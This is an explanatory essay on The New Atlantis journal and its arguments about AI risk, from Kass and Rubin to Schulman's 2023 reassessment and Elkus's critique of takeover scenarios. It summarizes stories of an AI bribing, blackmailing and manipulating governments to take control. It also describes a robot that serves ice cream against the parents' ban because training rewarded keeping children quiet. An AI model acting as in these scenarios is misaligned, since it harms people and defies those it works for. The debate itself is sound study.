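# The New Atlantis in the AI Risk Debate: Its Position and Its Reception

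## The journal and the camps it argues with

*The New Atlantis* is an American quarterly about science, technology and society, edited in Washington, D.C., that publishes long essays for general readers. It has covered artificial intelligence since its first issue, in spring 2003. Its writers hold an unusual position in the debate over AI risk, which is about whether machines far more capable than people could end up killing or ruling them. They distrust the people who want such machines, and often distrust the people who fear them for a related reason. Several of the writers think both sides start from the same narrow view of a human being as a problem-solver that happens to have a body.

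That view is older than the present AI industry. It came out of a quarrel about medicine.

### Founders, editors and publisher

The Ethics and Public Policy Center, a socially conservative think tank in Washington, launched the journal on May 20, 2003. In the think tank's announcement, *The New Atlantis Journal Launches* (2003), the first editor, Eric Cohen, complained that policymakers know too little about science and that scientists think too little about how their research affects society. Cohen ran the journal until February 2007, according to The New Atlantis. Adam Keiper, whom the journal lists as a cofounder, then edited it for ten years. Ari Schulman took over in the summer of 2017 and is still the editor. From 2010 the think tank published the journal in a joint venture with a nonprofit, the Center for the Study of Technology and Society, which became the sole owner and publisher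 on January 1, 2018, according to the think tank's *The New Atlantis Becomes Independent* (2018).

The journal takes its name from *New Atlantis* (1627), a fable by Francis Bacon about an island society that lives by organized research. Bacon was an English philosopher and champion of modern science, but the name suggests ambivalence about science rather than simple enthusiasm. In *Our Purpose*, a statement on the journal's website, the editors write that Bacon's book perhaps "seduces more than it warns." They call dehumanization the core worry about technology and want to avoid both utopian dreams and dystopian dread.

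They also call the journal nonpartisan. Keiper, while he was editor, described its way of thinking in *National Review* as "particularly American and conservative." Both descriptions seem fair. The journal's writers have mostly favored nuclear power, genetically modified food and crewed missions to Mars, and mostly opposed cloning and the genetic redesign of people. The editors occasionally print the other side. *The Case for Enhancing People*, which defends much that the founders opposed, appeared in the journal. Its funding comes from many sources. In a letter for the twentieth anniversary, Schulman told readers of The New Atlantis (2023) that subscriptions and other earnings brought in about a fifth of the budget, and that the rest came from 10 to 15 grants and a few hundred individual gifts a year. He estimated the readership at 700,000 to 1.1 million people a year.

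Editors review the journal's articles, including those on AI, but outside specialists do not referee them as they would for a scientific journal. The editor said so in 2016, after the journal ran a long review of research on sexuality and gender that several members of the Johns Hopkins faculty accused of misrepresenting the science. His letter, which Throckmorton printed in *The Editor of The New Atlantis Responds to My Critique*, compares the practice to that of other magazines for a general audience. The lack of outside review hardly matters for an essay on what a person is, but it means that readers must judge a claim about what an AI system can or cannot do on the writer's evidence alone.

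### The question Leon Kass wanted people to ask

Leon Kass, a physician turned philosopher, wrote the lead essay of the first issue. He was then chairman of the President's Council on Bioethics, which George W. Bush had created in November 2001 to advise him on the ethics of biomedical science. *Ageless Bodies, Happy Souls*, which Kass had first given as a lecture at the think tank, is about using drugs, implants and altered genes to make healthy people live longer or feel happier.

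Kass begins with safety, as most people would. Athletes who take steroids risk heart disease, and anything strong enough to improve one system of the body is probably strong enough to harm another. He sets this concern aside because free people accept risks for things they want, and regulators and lawsuits catch the worst products. In his view, the real question is what to think of these powers once they work safely. He also sets fairness aside, because sharing a bad thing equally does not make it good. He gives more weight to freedom, since once most children take a memory drug, soon no parent will dare to refuse it. Even when a drug is safe, available to everyone and freely chosen, Kass is still uneasy, and he spends the rest of the essay trying to explain why.

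Much of his answer concerns means. Someone who overcomes fear by facing frightening things can understand how the practice led to the result, and the result is his own doing. A pill may bring the same calm, but the person who takes it contributes nothing and learns nothing. "A drug to induce fearlessness does not produce courage," he writes. He objects to changes that bypass a person's understanding and effort, not to artificial means as such. He is grateful for medicine, and he allows that a drug to steady a neurosurgeon's hand does not diminish the work, because the skill is still the surgeon's. His observation that using a calculator does not make anyone a knower of arithmetic applies directly to AI.

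Kass sees part of the weakness in his own argument. Michael Sandel, a political philosopher on the same Council, had proposed that people should respect life as a gift. Kass replies that malaria and cancer also come from nature, so the fact that something is given cannot tell anyone whether to leave it alone. He openly accepts that his case requires something good about human nature in particular, and he argues for this mostly through examples such as courage, love and learning. One transhumanist reply is that he never defines the human nature he wants to protect. That seems right, but it is less damaging than it sounds, since people can recognize courage without being able to define it.

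The President's Council on Bioethics adopted the same order of concerns, partly in the same words, in *Beyond Therapy* (2003). The report lists safety, fairness, equal access and liberty as "familiar" sources of concern and reserves the word "essential" for worries about hubris, the dignity of human activity, personal identity and what a full life consists of. It also organizes its chapters around human desires (better children, superior performance, ageless bodies, happy souls) rather than technologies such as gene therapy or psychiatric drugs.

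The Council and the journal shared people as well as ideas. Cohen was a consultant to the Council, Yuval Levin worked on its staff, and the theologian Gilbert Meilaender was a member. All three wrote for the first issue and were still on the masthead of The New Atlantis (2020). For the fourth issue, the editors asked five authors to reflect on *Beyond Therapy*, beginning with McClay in *Science and Self-Government*.

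Cohen defended the approach in his founding editorial for The New Atlantis (2003). Bioethics, he wrote, had shrunk to two concerns, maximizing personal choice and distributing medical resources more equally, and neither explains how biotechnology will change "how we live, what we value, and who we are." Opponents thought his alternative was worse. Elizabeth Blackburn, a biologist whom the administration dropped from the Council in 2004, worried in an article with her fellow member Janet Rowley that the Council's reports might distort the promise of biomedical research. In 2006 the bioethicist Ruth Macklin called the conservative movement in her field "mean-spirited, mystical, and emotional," and treated the journal as representative of it. Barack Obama closed the Council in 2009 and said he wanted a body that would offer practical policy options. The implied complaint has some force, because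 someone who thinks a drug is unsafe can ask a regulator to ban it, but it is much less clear what someone who thinks the drug makes effort pointless should ask for.

### Charles Rubin and the "extinctionists"

Near the end of that editorial, Cohen asked how biotechnology and AI would change people's relationship with animals and machines, and so their sense of what is uniquely human. Later in the same issue, Charles T. Rubin, a political scientist at Duquesne University, wrote about machines in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature*. Its subtitle is "On the project to make human beings extinct," which he means literally. According to Rubin, a small and accomplished group in AI and robotics expects machines to replace humanity, is working to bring this about, and thinks it would be good. He calls them extinctionists.

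His main witness is Hans Moravec, a pioneer of mobile robots at Carnegie Mellon University. In *Mind Children* (1988) Moravec looked forward to a "postbiological" world in which humanity's "own artificial progeny" have taken its place. Rubin also draws on *Beyond Humanity*, by Gregory Paul and Earl Cox, and on the inventor Ray Kurzweil. He pieces together the story that they tell:

1. The brain is a physical machine, so engineers can in principle understand and duplicate everything it does.
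2. Computers get faster and cheaper at an accelerating rate, and will match and then pass the brain.
3. A machine that responds just as a person does has as good a claim to consciousness as one's neighbor.
4. Scanning will allow engineers to copy individual minds into hardware.
5. Some people will turn themselves into machines. The others will lose the evolutionary competition, and a few may survive on something like a reservation.

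Rubin finds nearly every step doubtful, but he declines to rest his case on that, because calling the project impossible would mean betting that one knows the limits of human ingenuity, which nobody does. Rubin (2018) later held to this position, writing that an effort to create a human-like mind may well not be "a fool's errand." The progress of AI since 2003 therefore does not count against the essay, since Rubin never predicted failure. He asks whether the promised future would be any good, applying to computers the question Kass asked about drugs.

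His first argument is that nobody would be there to enjoy it. Moravec holds that a person is a pattern, and that whatever preserves the pattern preserves the person: "The rest is jelly." Rubin answers that people's bodies are closely connected to what they want, understand and owe to others. A copy that never forgets, thinks many times faster and has different senses would have little in common with the original, perhaps as little as an adult has with the infant they once were. If the copy is a stranger, nobody has a reason to become one for the sake of immortality and endless pleasure, which appeal to humans because of human limits. Rubin adds that a lemur could not have imagined a good human life and would be terrified if dropped into one.

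The second argument is about how the machines would behave. Moravec expects them to treat humanity as a parent. Rubin asks why "prey" would not be the more likely word. He argues that love, curiosity and compassion belong to creatures with a particular biology, and that a being that designs itself has no obvious reason to keep them. He points out that Kurzweil himself expects about half of the machine world's computing power to go to security, which suggests that world would not be peaceful. The later literature on AI takeover also argues that great intelligence does not bring kindness to humans. Rubin made this argument in a conservative quarterly before most of that literature existed.

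The charge of seeking extinction is harder to assess, because the writers Rubin accuses would deny it. Paul and Cox wrote that humanity would lose only "its physical existence as a biological life form." If a person is a pattern, nobody need die out, and what Rubin calls extinction they would call survival. The charge therefore depends on his first argument. It holds best against Moravec, who admitted that his immortals would change piece by piece until their old memories sat in "a dusty archive." It is weaker against Kurzweil, who says "we will be software" and plainly expects to be included. Four authors are also too few to show how common the attitude was among people who worked on AI. Rubin does not say that it was common, only that commercial, military and medical incentives would push the technology in the same direction whatever anyone's motives were.

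His remedy is mild. He sees little promise in limiting the power of computers, since people rely on them too heavily. He would rather defend the human goods that depend on being mortal, so that fewer people are tempted by the exchange. John Messerly, a philosopher at an institute friendly to transhumanism, summarized the essay as advice to reject transhumanist ideals and accept human finitude.

### The camps

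The names for the camps in the AI debate are loose, and several began as insults. The same person can belong to more than one camp.

- Transhumanists hold that people should use technology to overcome the biological limits of human beings, including aging and perhaps death. Rubin treats Moravec's *Mind Children* as the movement's founding text.
- Boosters expect advanced AI to bring great benefits and want it built quickly. They need not care about transcending the body; many just want cures and economic growth.
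- Doomers think advanced AI is likely to destroy or disempower humanity. Some of them dislike the nickname.
- AI skeptics think that others overstate the abilities or the importance of AI. Some of them regard talk of doom as a kind of advertising, because it flatters the product.
- Rationalists are the community around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the online forum LessWrong, where people try to reason with fewer errors. They were among the earliest to argue that AI could be an existential risk, a danger that could end humanity or permanently ruin its future.
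- Effective altruists use evidence and calculation to look for the ways of doing the most good. Many began with global poverty, and a large part of the movement later made AI risk a priority.

Transhumanism connects the boosters and the doomers, despite their apparent opposition. In the 1990s many people who later worked on AI risk, including Yudkowsky, talked on the mailing list of the Extropians, an early transhumanist group whose institute later called *The New Atlantis* a rallying point for "neo-Luddites." In 2000 Yudkowsky helped found the Singularity Institute, at first to bring about smarter-than-human AI sooner. Within a few years he concluded that such a machine would be extremely dangerous unless somebody first worked out how to give it safe motives, and the institute changed its purpose accordingly. The philosopher Nick Bostrom took a similar path, cofounding the World Transhumanist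 Association in 1998 and later directing the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which for years shared offices with the central organization of effective altruism.

Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks shows how close the two projects were. He lists as one disaster a future in which human life goes on but humanity permanently loses its chance to develop into something "posthuman." By that definition, humanity would suffer an existential catastrophe if it gave up on technological progress and so stayed as it is for good. Kass might well call part of that outcome a success. The two men disagree about what there is to lose, and no forecast of what AI will do could settle that disagreement.

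This history partly explains why the journal's writers treat transhumanism and AI risk together, but it does not show that they are right to. Rubin's 2003 essay mentions neither Yudkowsky nor Bostrom, and the people it criticizes welcomed the future that those two came to fear. People can also worry about AI takeover without wanting to leave the body behind. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 about machines that pursue the wrong purpose, long before there was a transhumanist movement. The personal and historical link matters only if a New Atlantis writer shows that an argument about risk depends on a transhumanist idea of the mind. The journal's writers took on the risk argument directly in 2011, in an exchange that included *The Problem with 'Friendly' Artificial Intelligence*, on Yudkowsky's hope of building a powerful AI whose own motives would keep people safe.

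## The philosophical essays on mind and machine morality

Between 2006 and 2011 the journal published several essays that together make a case against both the people who want superhuman machines and the people who fear them. No single author sets out the whole case. Put together from their essays, it goes like this:

1. Boosters and doomers both judge a mind by what it does. Whatever gives the right responses is thinking.
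2. Both think of a mind as a pattern that engineers could lift out of the brain and run on something else.
3. Both therefore expect that engineers could give a machine good motives without giving it anything like a human life.
4. This is wrong, because human thought and goodness grow out of a body with needs.
5. So the hopes and the fears about superhuman machines rest on the same mistake.

Mark Halpern wrote about behavior in 2006, and Ari Schulman wrote about patterns and brains in 2009. Two companion essays from summer 2011, one by Charles Rubin and one by Adam Keiper and Schulman, deal with motives and needs. Rubin comes closest to stating the objection outright when he writes that people who want to make machines moral work from the "same materialist premises" as the inventors in a play whose robots wipe out humanity. The conclusion about fear is only implied, and it is not clear that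 any of the four authors would accept it. Rubin thinks that a supposedly friendly AI might still destroy everyone.

### Whether good answers show thinking

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden person or computer. If interrogators cannot tell which is which, Turing saw no good reason to deny that the computer thinks. In *The Trouble with the Turing Test*, published in The New Atlantis, Halpern objects that people assume on sight that any human being thinks, and use conversation only to judge how well others think, not whether they think.

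Halpern then imagines a world with only one table of sines, whose owner knows no mathematics. The owner can sell instant, correct answers, and his customers will take him for a genius. The real thinking happened earlier, when somebody worked out the table. Halpern holds that every clever program is like this: "Machine intelligence is really in the past." His example simplifies one by the philosopher John Searle, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by looking up the symbols.

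The computer scientist Scott Aaronson replied within months in *Alan Turing, moralist*. He asks whether the brain's intelligence isn't also a preserved fragment of the past, in its case of a billion years of evolution. He also thinks Halpern draws the line in the wrong place, because nobody has direct evidence that anyone else thinks. If there is a line, he argues, it runs between oneself and everybody else. He reads Turing as making a moral plea to judge others by their relevant behavior, and admits he has no argument for this that isn't circular.

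Aaronson's point about evolution seems right, since if having a history disqualified a skill, human skills would be disqualified too. But Halpern is right that the source of an answer matters, because a customer who found out about the table would have good reason to stop admiring its owner.

The empirical half of Halpern's essay has aged badly. His main evidence is a contest held in Boston in 1991, with ten judges and eight terminals, six of them run by programs. The winning program convinced five judges that it was human, largely by repeating their own words back to them, while three judges mistook a woman who knew a great deal about Shakespeare for a computer. The contest's sponsor, Hugh Loebner, complained in a letter to The New Atlantis that Halpern had relied on obsolete data. Halpern also suggested that judges could unmask any program by demanding replies to the ideas in a question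 and penalizing it for repeating the key words, but a current chatbot would pass that test easily.

Halpern allowed that the failures could reverse "tomorrow" and insisted that success would prove nothing, so his philosophical point does not depend on his evidence. But the sine table is a poor model of current systems. It holds only answers that somebody has already worked out, while chatbots routinely answer questions that nobody has asked before. One could stretch "stored human intelligence" to cover those answers too, but then Aaronson's reply about evolution applies again.

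### Whether a mind comes apart from its brain

Schulman (2009), in *Why Minds Are Not Like Computers*, makes a more careful argument that starts with how computers work. An employee told to alphabetize a shelf of books can use several methods, and the boss, who cares only about the sorted shelf, need not know which. Programmers call a part a black box if people can use it without knowing how it works. A computer consists of layers of black boxes, from the files a user opens at the top to the transistors switching on and off at the bottom. Engineers design each layer so that a person can explain everything in it without mentioning the others, which is why the same program can run on very different machines.

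People who call the mind a pattern and the brain its "substrate" assume that brains have layers like those of a computer. Schulman sees little reason to believe this, because nobody designed the brain and scientists divide nature into physics, chemistry and psychology for their own convenience. A complete account of some chemicals, for example, has to include physics. He calls the mind a "tangled hierarchy" because changes in thought alter brain tissue and changes in the tissue alter thought.

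He applies this to a thought experiment by the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, in which computer chips replace a person's neurons one at a time, each with the same inputs and outputs as the cell it replaces. Pylyshyn found it astonishing that the person might keep talking normally while gradually ceasing to mean anything by it. Schulman agrees that this would be astonishing if a neuron is a black box, but if it isn't, the story describes a slow death. Nobody has a specification for a neuron either, so engineers would have to copy it from observation. Schulman asks whether a copy that was right 99.9 percent of the time would be good enough in a system that performs billions of steps.

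This is a strong argument against confident talk of uploading people but a weaker one against AI, as Schulman partly recognizes. He is less certain than Halpern, since he faults Searle for concluding from one program that does not understand Chinese that no program could. He also allows that duplicating the mind at a very low level "may indeed prove possible." And engineers do not have to copy a brain to build something capable. Schulman wrote that children's stories were still too difficult for computers after decades of effort. Language models now follow them without trouble, and their developers used general learning techniques and huge amounts of data rather than copying neurons or writing out the rules of reason. Schulman had noticed this approach and regarded it as a retreat from understanding the mind.

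He did the most to attack the picture of the mind as a computer, and his critique led him to a closing warning much like those of AI doomers. If people build AI without understanding intelligence, he writes, "we will have no idea how to control it." He adds that they will not be able to apply it to anything useful, which was wrong. His point about control is close to a standard worry about today's models, whose developers cannot fully explain what happens inside them.

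### Arguing with transhumanists directly

The journal's writers had some direct contact with their opponents before 2011. In 2008 the President's Council on Bioethics printed an essay by Nick Bostrom together with a reply by Rubin. Bostrom's *Dignity and Enhancement* (2008) distinguishes the moral status that philosophers usually grant equally to all normal people from dignity as a quality, an excellence that comes in degrees. He takes his account of this quality from Aurel Kolnai, a Hungarian-born philosopher who saw dignity in cats and a bare Spanish plateau. Bostrom thinks technology could increase people's dignity in this second sense. People with better self-control, who relied less on television, would be more dignified. People with far more compassion might be less dignified, because the state of the world would keep upsetting them. Calm that comes from a pill could also count as dignified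 if taking the pill reflected the person's deepest wishes.

In The New Atlantis' *Commentary on Bostrom* (2008), Rubin argues that Kolnai is the wrong thinker for Bostrom to borrow from. For Kolnai, dignity shows in how people bear things they did not choose. Bostrom ends by imagining a "Plastic World" where posthumans can reshape themselves and their surroundings at will. Rubin thinks they would have nothing left to bear. He suggests they might stage "dignity games," much as Americans watch costume dramas about vanished gentlemen.

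Rubin also asks why such powerful beings would restrain themselves. Conquerors have sometimes shown mercy because they feared God, or because their own luck might turn. Bostrom expects his posthumans to hold back out of "quiet values," but Rubin doubts that those values would be enough. His question is close to the one Yudkowsky was asking about machines, and it applies whether or not the mind is a computer. According to The New Atlantis, Bostrom declined an offer to respond.

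The tone was less polite on the journal's blog, Futurisms. In November 2009 its writers rebuked the transhumanist blogger Michael Anissimov for claiming that they had religious motives, and said that their arguments were humanistic and open to anyone's inspection. In the comments, Yudkowsky challenged them to name one paper by an opponent of enhancement that dealt with transhumanist writers he considered advanced, including Bostrom and himself, rather than with Ray Kurzweil. They pointed him to Rubin's work, including a chapter in a 2008 book. A later commenter, apparently Yudkowsky, conceded that the chapter "seems reasonably engaged."

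In another post on the blog, The New Atlantis reported that Anissimov had credited Rubin with helping him see a potentially serious problem in transhumanist thinking. The bloggers criticized Anissimov's case for reducing existential risk. They warned that such a cause easily comes to justify any means, and called this "the logic of crusading totalitarianism."

Munkittrick (2010), who worked for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a transhumanist think tank, complained in *New Atlantis’ Response to Hughes’ Problems of Transhumanism* that he could tell what the bloggers were against but not what they were for. Keiper emailed him that they were not chefs but "more like the food critics who want to help you find a better restaurant." Criticism is a reasonable job for a blog, but anyone who says that the other side has a false picture of human beings will eventually have to offer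 a better one.

### Rubin on robots and responsibility

*Machine Morality and Human Responsibility*, Rubin's essay in The New Atlantis, examines Yudkowsky's work. In 2001 Yudkowsky had proposed building a machine that could learn to be friendly, so that nobody would need to write a full list of right and wrong actions. Its programmers would answer its questions about real and imaginary cases. Rubin wonders what qualifies programmers to teach ethics. If the machine learns from ordinary people, it will inherit their confusion and disagreements, and being no worse than an average person is a low standard for something with enormous power. If it becomes better than people, some of its best decisions will look wrong to them, and they will be unable to tell superior judgment from a malfunction.

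That last difficulty is real. Safety researchers still struggle with how to supervise a system whose reasoning people cannot check.

Rubin is less convincing when he describes what Yudkowsky believes. Yudkowsky expected a friendly machine to have motives unlike human ones. Rubin treats this as the view that its motives don't matter and only its outward behavior counts. Yet Keiper and Schulman, in the same issue of The New Atlantis, quote Yudkowsky as wanting to create "a Friendly will," which is entirely a matter of motives. The charge of judging minds by behavior also fits doomers in general poorly, because one of their main fears is a machine that behaves well only while people can still correct it.

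Most of Rubin's essay is about *R.U.R.*, the 1921 play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek that introduced the word "robot." The inventors in the play start with a human being and remove whatever a worker does not need. They leave out pain, for instance, but robots that feel no pain are careless with their bodies, so the company's head of research sets about putting it back. He also makes a few hundred robots more irritable, because a visitor who pities them hopes this will bring them closer to humans. One of those robots starts the robots' revolt. Rubin thinks the inventors fail because they believe they know which parts of a person matter.

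Rubin is at least as interested in what happens to the humans. They stop having children before the robots kill them, and one character blames a life in which nobody has to work or suffer. Rubin thinks the revolt only reveals a dependence that would have existed even if every robot had worked as planned. He asks whether any good can come of making machines more responsible so that people can be less so. Someone who believes the mind is a computer program could still find this troubling.

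### The babysitter and the ice cream

Keiper and Schulman wrote their essay in response to Rubin's. They begin with the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws, which require robots not to harm people, to obey them, and to protect themselves, in that order of priority. Yudkowsky disliked these laws because they restrain a robot that may want to do something else, and he preferred a robot that wants to behave well. In the definition The New Atlantis quotes from him, a friendly being "does what you ask," so long as it causes no involuntary pain, death, bodily alteration or "violation of personal environment." It also tries to do something about those harms when it sees them. Keiper and Schulman find this nearly identical to Asimov's first two laws, except that the robot complies enthusiastically.

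They test the definition on a small case. A busy couple leaves a friendly robot in charge of the children, and one child asks for a bowl of ice cream. By the definition, the robot should serve it, since the child asked and nobody suffers an involuntary harm. But the robot knows that fat and sugar carry risks, so perhaps it should refuse, though it also knows that children can eat too little fat. The answer might depend on whether the child has had dinner or wants only a little. It might also change if he is terribly sad and nothing else will cheer him up, or if a recent study has found that some chemical used in dairy production may harm some children. If he starts eating without permission, the robot has to decide whether to stop him and with how much force. To be certain of doing right by the child, it would first have to settle open questions in medicine, psychology, parenting and law.

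Other cases are harder. Climbing a tree is dangerous but may also be good for a child. An armed robot that sees one man about to shoot another will break the definition whether it fires or not. More computing power would help predict outcomes, but people also disagree about how much each outcome matters. Keiper and Schulman conclude that to guarantee good conduct, "we would first have to solve all of ethics." They add that this would probably mean solving philosophy, which would take a complete theory of everything. They give no argument for those further steps, but their conclusion about ethics does not depend on them.

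Yudkowsky would have agreed with much of this. By 2008 he insisted that programmers should not write their own values into an AI, and that no phrase like "make people happy" could describe what it should do. He wanted the machine to work out what humanity would want after much more thought, and to act where those wishes agree. The definition that Keiper and Schulman attack dates from 2001, and even then he called such content a very small part of the design. But his later plan doesn't remove the problem, because somebody still has to make the ethical decisions about whose wishes count and how to combine them when they conflict.

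Keiper and Schulman then turn from rules to sympathy, quoting Hans Jonas, a philosopher who wrote about biology and technology. Jonas reasons that living things have needs because they must keep renewing themselves or die. Animals feel these needs as hunger, fear and desire, and in his view those feelings turn things in the world into goals, which sensory information alone could not do. Keiper and Schulman infer that an AI without longings could not comprehend human ones and "cannot be our friend."

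Rationalists usually answer arguments of this type by distinguishing between understanding a wish and caring about it. They compare a superintelligence to a genie that knows exactly what its master meant and has no interest in providing it. A machine clever enough to be dangerous could predict what the child wants and what the parents would say, but it might still do something else because its goals are different. Its makers would have to make it care about the right things from the start, while they still understood human values poorly. They could not wait for the machine to become wise enough to do this for them.

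If Keiper and Schulman mean that a machine without needs would not sympathize with people, they have described the danger that worries the doomers. If they mean instead that it could not work out what people want, current AI is evidence against their claim. A chatbot can explain why a sad six-year-old wants ice cream and why his father might say no. A machine that never feels hunger may be unable to know what hunger is like, but it could still manage or manipulate hungry people.

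A related answer is that danger requires competence at reaching goals, not consciousness. A chess program beats the people who play against it, even though Jonas might deny that it has any real goal, since nothing is at stake for it.

None of these answers was a reply to the journal. Yudkowsky made his in an argument with another blogger three years before the essay appeared, and the comparison with the genie was aimed at other critics. The answers address the type of argument Keiper and Schulman make, but not some of the essay's details.

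### What is left of the objection

Schulman later summarized the essay on Futurisms. He wrote in The New Atlantis that a sentient, autonomous being with a guarantee of friendliness is "a technical impossibility." Nobody has shown that current AI systems are sentient, so they are not an exact test of this claim, but they are closer to one than anything that existed in 2011. An assistant given the ice cream question today will probably ask about allergies and what the parents have said, and suggest a small bowl after dinner. Its developers did not solve ethics before training it on a very large amount of human writing, and then on judgments about which answers are better. This training is fairly similar to the lessons from programmers that Rubin found hard to take seriously. Teenage babysitters also work without a complete theory of ethics, and they can call the parents for guidance.

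The example suggests that a guarantee of decent behavior would be extremely hard to give, but it does not show that a machine needs a complete moral theory to behave decently. Keiper and Schulman have been right so far about the difficulty, since no developer can promise how a model will act in every situation. This does not prove that a guarantee is impossible, and the reason for the difficulty is often more mundane than the one they gave. A robot might know that the parents have forbidden ice cream and serve it anyway because its training rewarded it for keeping children quiet. It would fail because it had learned the wrong goal, not because it had met a hard problem in moral philosophy.

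The argument that boosters and doomers share a mistake is much stronger against the boosters' hopes than against the doomers' fears. People can live forever as software only if the mind is a pattern that would survive the move, and Schulman gives good reasons to doubt that it is. The claim that goodness depends on bodily needs is plausible for human beings, though Keiper and Schulman do not show that nothing else could produce reliable concern for others. If they are right, trustworthy machines will be even harder to build than the doomers suppose. The doomers' fear requires only a very capable machine with the wrong aims. To dismiss it, a critic has to show that such a machine is unlikely or that it could not get the power it would need. Adam Elkus later addressed such takeover scenarios in the journal.

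## The journal's judgments of AI since ChatGPT

In summer 2023, about half a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the journal published a symposium called "They're Here… The AI Moment Has Arrived." In the first essay, Ari Schulman, the journal's editor, argued that the new systems deserved to be taken seriously. In another, Adam Elkus, who writes about strategy and technology, argued that they would have a hard time taking over the world.

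### Why Schulman gave up deep skepticism

Schulman had good reasons to be a skeptic. As a computer science student in the 2000s, he used a neural network to match textbook titles to their Amazon listings, and whenever he fixed one set of false matches he created several more. He later worked on Cyc, a project in Austin, Texas, that tries to give a computer common sense by having people write down facts about the world in a logical language. In his New Atlantis essay *Why This AI Moment May Be the Real Deal*, he reports that this had taken 2,000 person-years by the company's count.

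Engineers had entered facts into Cyc by hand, which helped it answer questions such as how tall the president was when John F. Kennedy was born. Google at the time usually answered 49 feet, the elevation of Kennedy's birthplace. Cyc could work out that the question was about Woodrow Wilson, who was 5 feet 11, but someone first had to translate the question into Cyc's notation. ChatGPT can handle the same question in plain English, without engineers having typed in the facts.

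Schulman gives seven reasons for thinking that this time was different:

1. The systems are general. No small adjustment would let a self-driving car take a medical school entrance exam, while GPT-4 scored in the 80th or 90th percentile on nearly every major academic test.
2. They cope with ordinary language.
3. They understand context.
4. They respond to what people say to them.
5. Their apparent grasp of the world is flexible, and nobody wrote it out as explicit rules.
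6. They learn in an equally flexible way. A few ideas work for text, images and sound, and a hobbyist can train a small version on a laptop.
7. Their mistakes are alien rather than nonsensical. A picture of a person with too many fingers is a mostly coherent picture.

Context is easy to overlook because people supply it without noticing. In Schulman's example, "I left my raincoat in the bathtub because it was still wet," "it" could grammatically refer to the bathtub, but listeners pick the raincoat because they know that a wet raincoat needs somewhere to drip and a wet bathtub needs no attention. ChatGPT usually interprets the sentence correctly, though the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued from the 1960s on that computers might never manage this. He reasoned that the list of such background facts is endless and that people mostly don't hold them as facts at all, but have what Schulman calls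 a posture toward the world.

On responsiveness, Schulman returns to Mark Halpern's demand that a machine reply to the ideas in a question. In 2006, Halpern thought no computer came close to meeting it. Schulman observes that ChatGPT can spell out its assumptions and try to correct itself when someone points out a mistake. It also invents sources, which he compares to a student trying to impress.

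Schulman's most important argument combines his fifth and sixth reasons. Earlier AI systems seemed less impressive once people saw how they worked. The chatbot ELIZA merely repeated people's words back to them, and the chess computer Deep Blue depended on a great deal of human work aimed at beating one man, Garry Kasparov. He argues that the new systems' methods are as general as their abilities, so the abilities are less likely to be a trick. That was a good inference in 2023, and later systems have supported it. Some of the technical detail is weaker. Schulman rejects the phrase "glorified autocomplete" partly because older programs predicted text a few characters at a time, but chatbots also produce text one small piece at a time.

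He does not think the systems have minds. People who see consciousness in ChatGPT "are deceived," he writes, and he holds that without consciousness ChatGPT isn't intelligent in the full sense. He gives no argument for this in the essay, and he has already conceded a good deal. Dreyfus thought background understanding came from having a body and a life. If a program with neither can act as though it had that understanding, the lack of a body is a poor guide to what a program will be able to do.

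Schulman discusses extinction only briefly. "It's right to worry about this," he writes, though he finds it hard to imagine a plausible path from the systems of 2023 to a machine takeover. He fears that too much attention to extinction will lead people to play down likelier problems, such as dramatic upheavals in jobs. He offers no evidence that worrying about one makes people neglect the other, and plenty of people worry about both. But he never calls the danger a fantasy or a sales pitch, as some AI skeptics do.

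Other contributors were less impressed by the technology. *AI Is a Hall of Mirrors*, published about a year into the chatbot boom, describes the output of language models as pastiche and says AI can't show people anything truly new "because it's not built that way." As a claim about knowledge, this is now false. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI described a proof of the local smoothing conjecture that its models found and that it published in October 2026. The conjecture, a problem about waves, had been open since 1991. The essay also complains that a machine built to please one user keeps him from encountering other people, an objection that a mathematical proof can't refute.

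### Elkus on friction

Elkus opens his New Atlantis essay *AI Can't Beat Stupid* with a story that the science writer Stuart Ritchie used to dramatize the danger of AI. In it, a villain with no body bribes, persuades and blackmails people until it controls enough weapons to kill everyone. In another story, from the forum LessWrong, a commercial language model teaches itself to hack, sets Western governments against one another and then manipulates Beijing. Elkus notes that only the humans in these stories run into difficulties.

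Elkus borrows the word "friction" from the Prussian military theorist Carl von Clausewitz, who used it for the things that make plans go wrong in practice, such as false reports and broken equipment. The worst source of friction is other people, including those on one's own side. Elkus gives the example of Vladimir Putin, who planned the 2022 invasion of Ukraine largely alone and in secret. Putin had to rely on informants and spies to learn who would collaborate and who would fight. Nobody dared to contradict him, so people at each level told their superiors what they wanted to hear. Elkus reasons that if a dictator with an army can be misled this badly, a program that depends on others for every physical act would probably fare worse.

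Elkus complains that researchers have thought hard about how machines might misread human orders, but hardly at all about how humans might frustrate a machine's orders. He also points to Uber and Lyft drivers, who together tricked their management software into raising prices. Fake users generate much of the data on the internet, he adds, so a machine that studied people through that data would often be studying other machines. American public health authorities had enormous knowledge and computing power during the Covid-19 pandemic and still failed to get the public to wear masks. Elkus imagines a comedy in which a machine bent on conquest simulates its campaign, gets swindled by hucksters and blocked by homeowners who oppose new building, and decides that humanity isn't worth ruling.

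Elkus admits that none of this can "decisively refute" the takeover scenarios, but he thinks it shows that they are bad science fiction, because in them human folly always works in the machine's favor.

He is right that many of the stories skip the hard part, but his best example also shows the limits of the argument. Putin's plan failed, yet the war has still killed an enormous number of people. A machine could likewise fail to rule the world and do terrible damage in trying. The mask example is weak for a different reason. Masks work only if most people cooperate, while a conspirator may need just a few accomplices.

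Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the leading AI textbook, had already made a well-known reply to arguments like Elkus's in *Human Compatible* (2019). He was answering the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who had argued that "smarter than humans" means nothing because intelligence has many dimensions. Russell writes that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people but survive only because people allow it. The blogger Scott Alexander quoted this reply with approval in his *Book Review* on Slate Star Codex. Applied to Elkus, the reply is that humans cleared the forests without having to predict what each chimpanzee would do or persuade any of them, so the animals' stubbornness made no difference.

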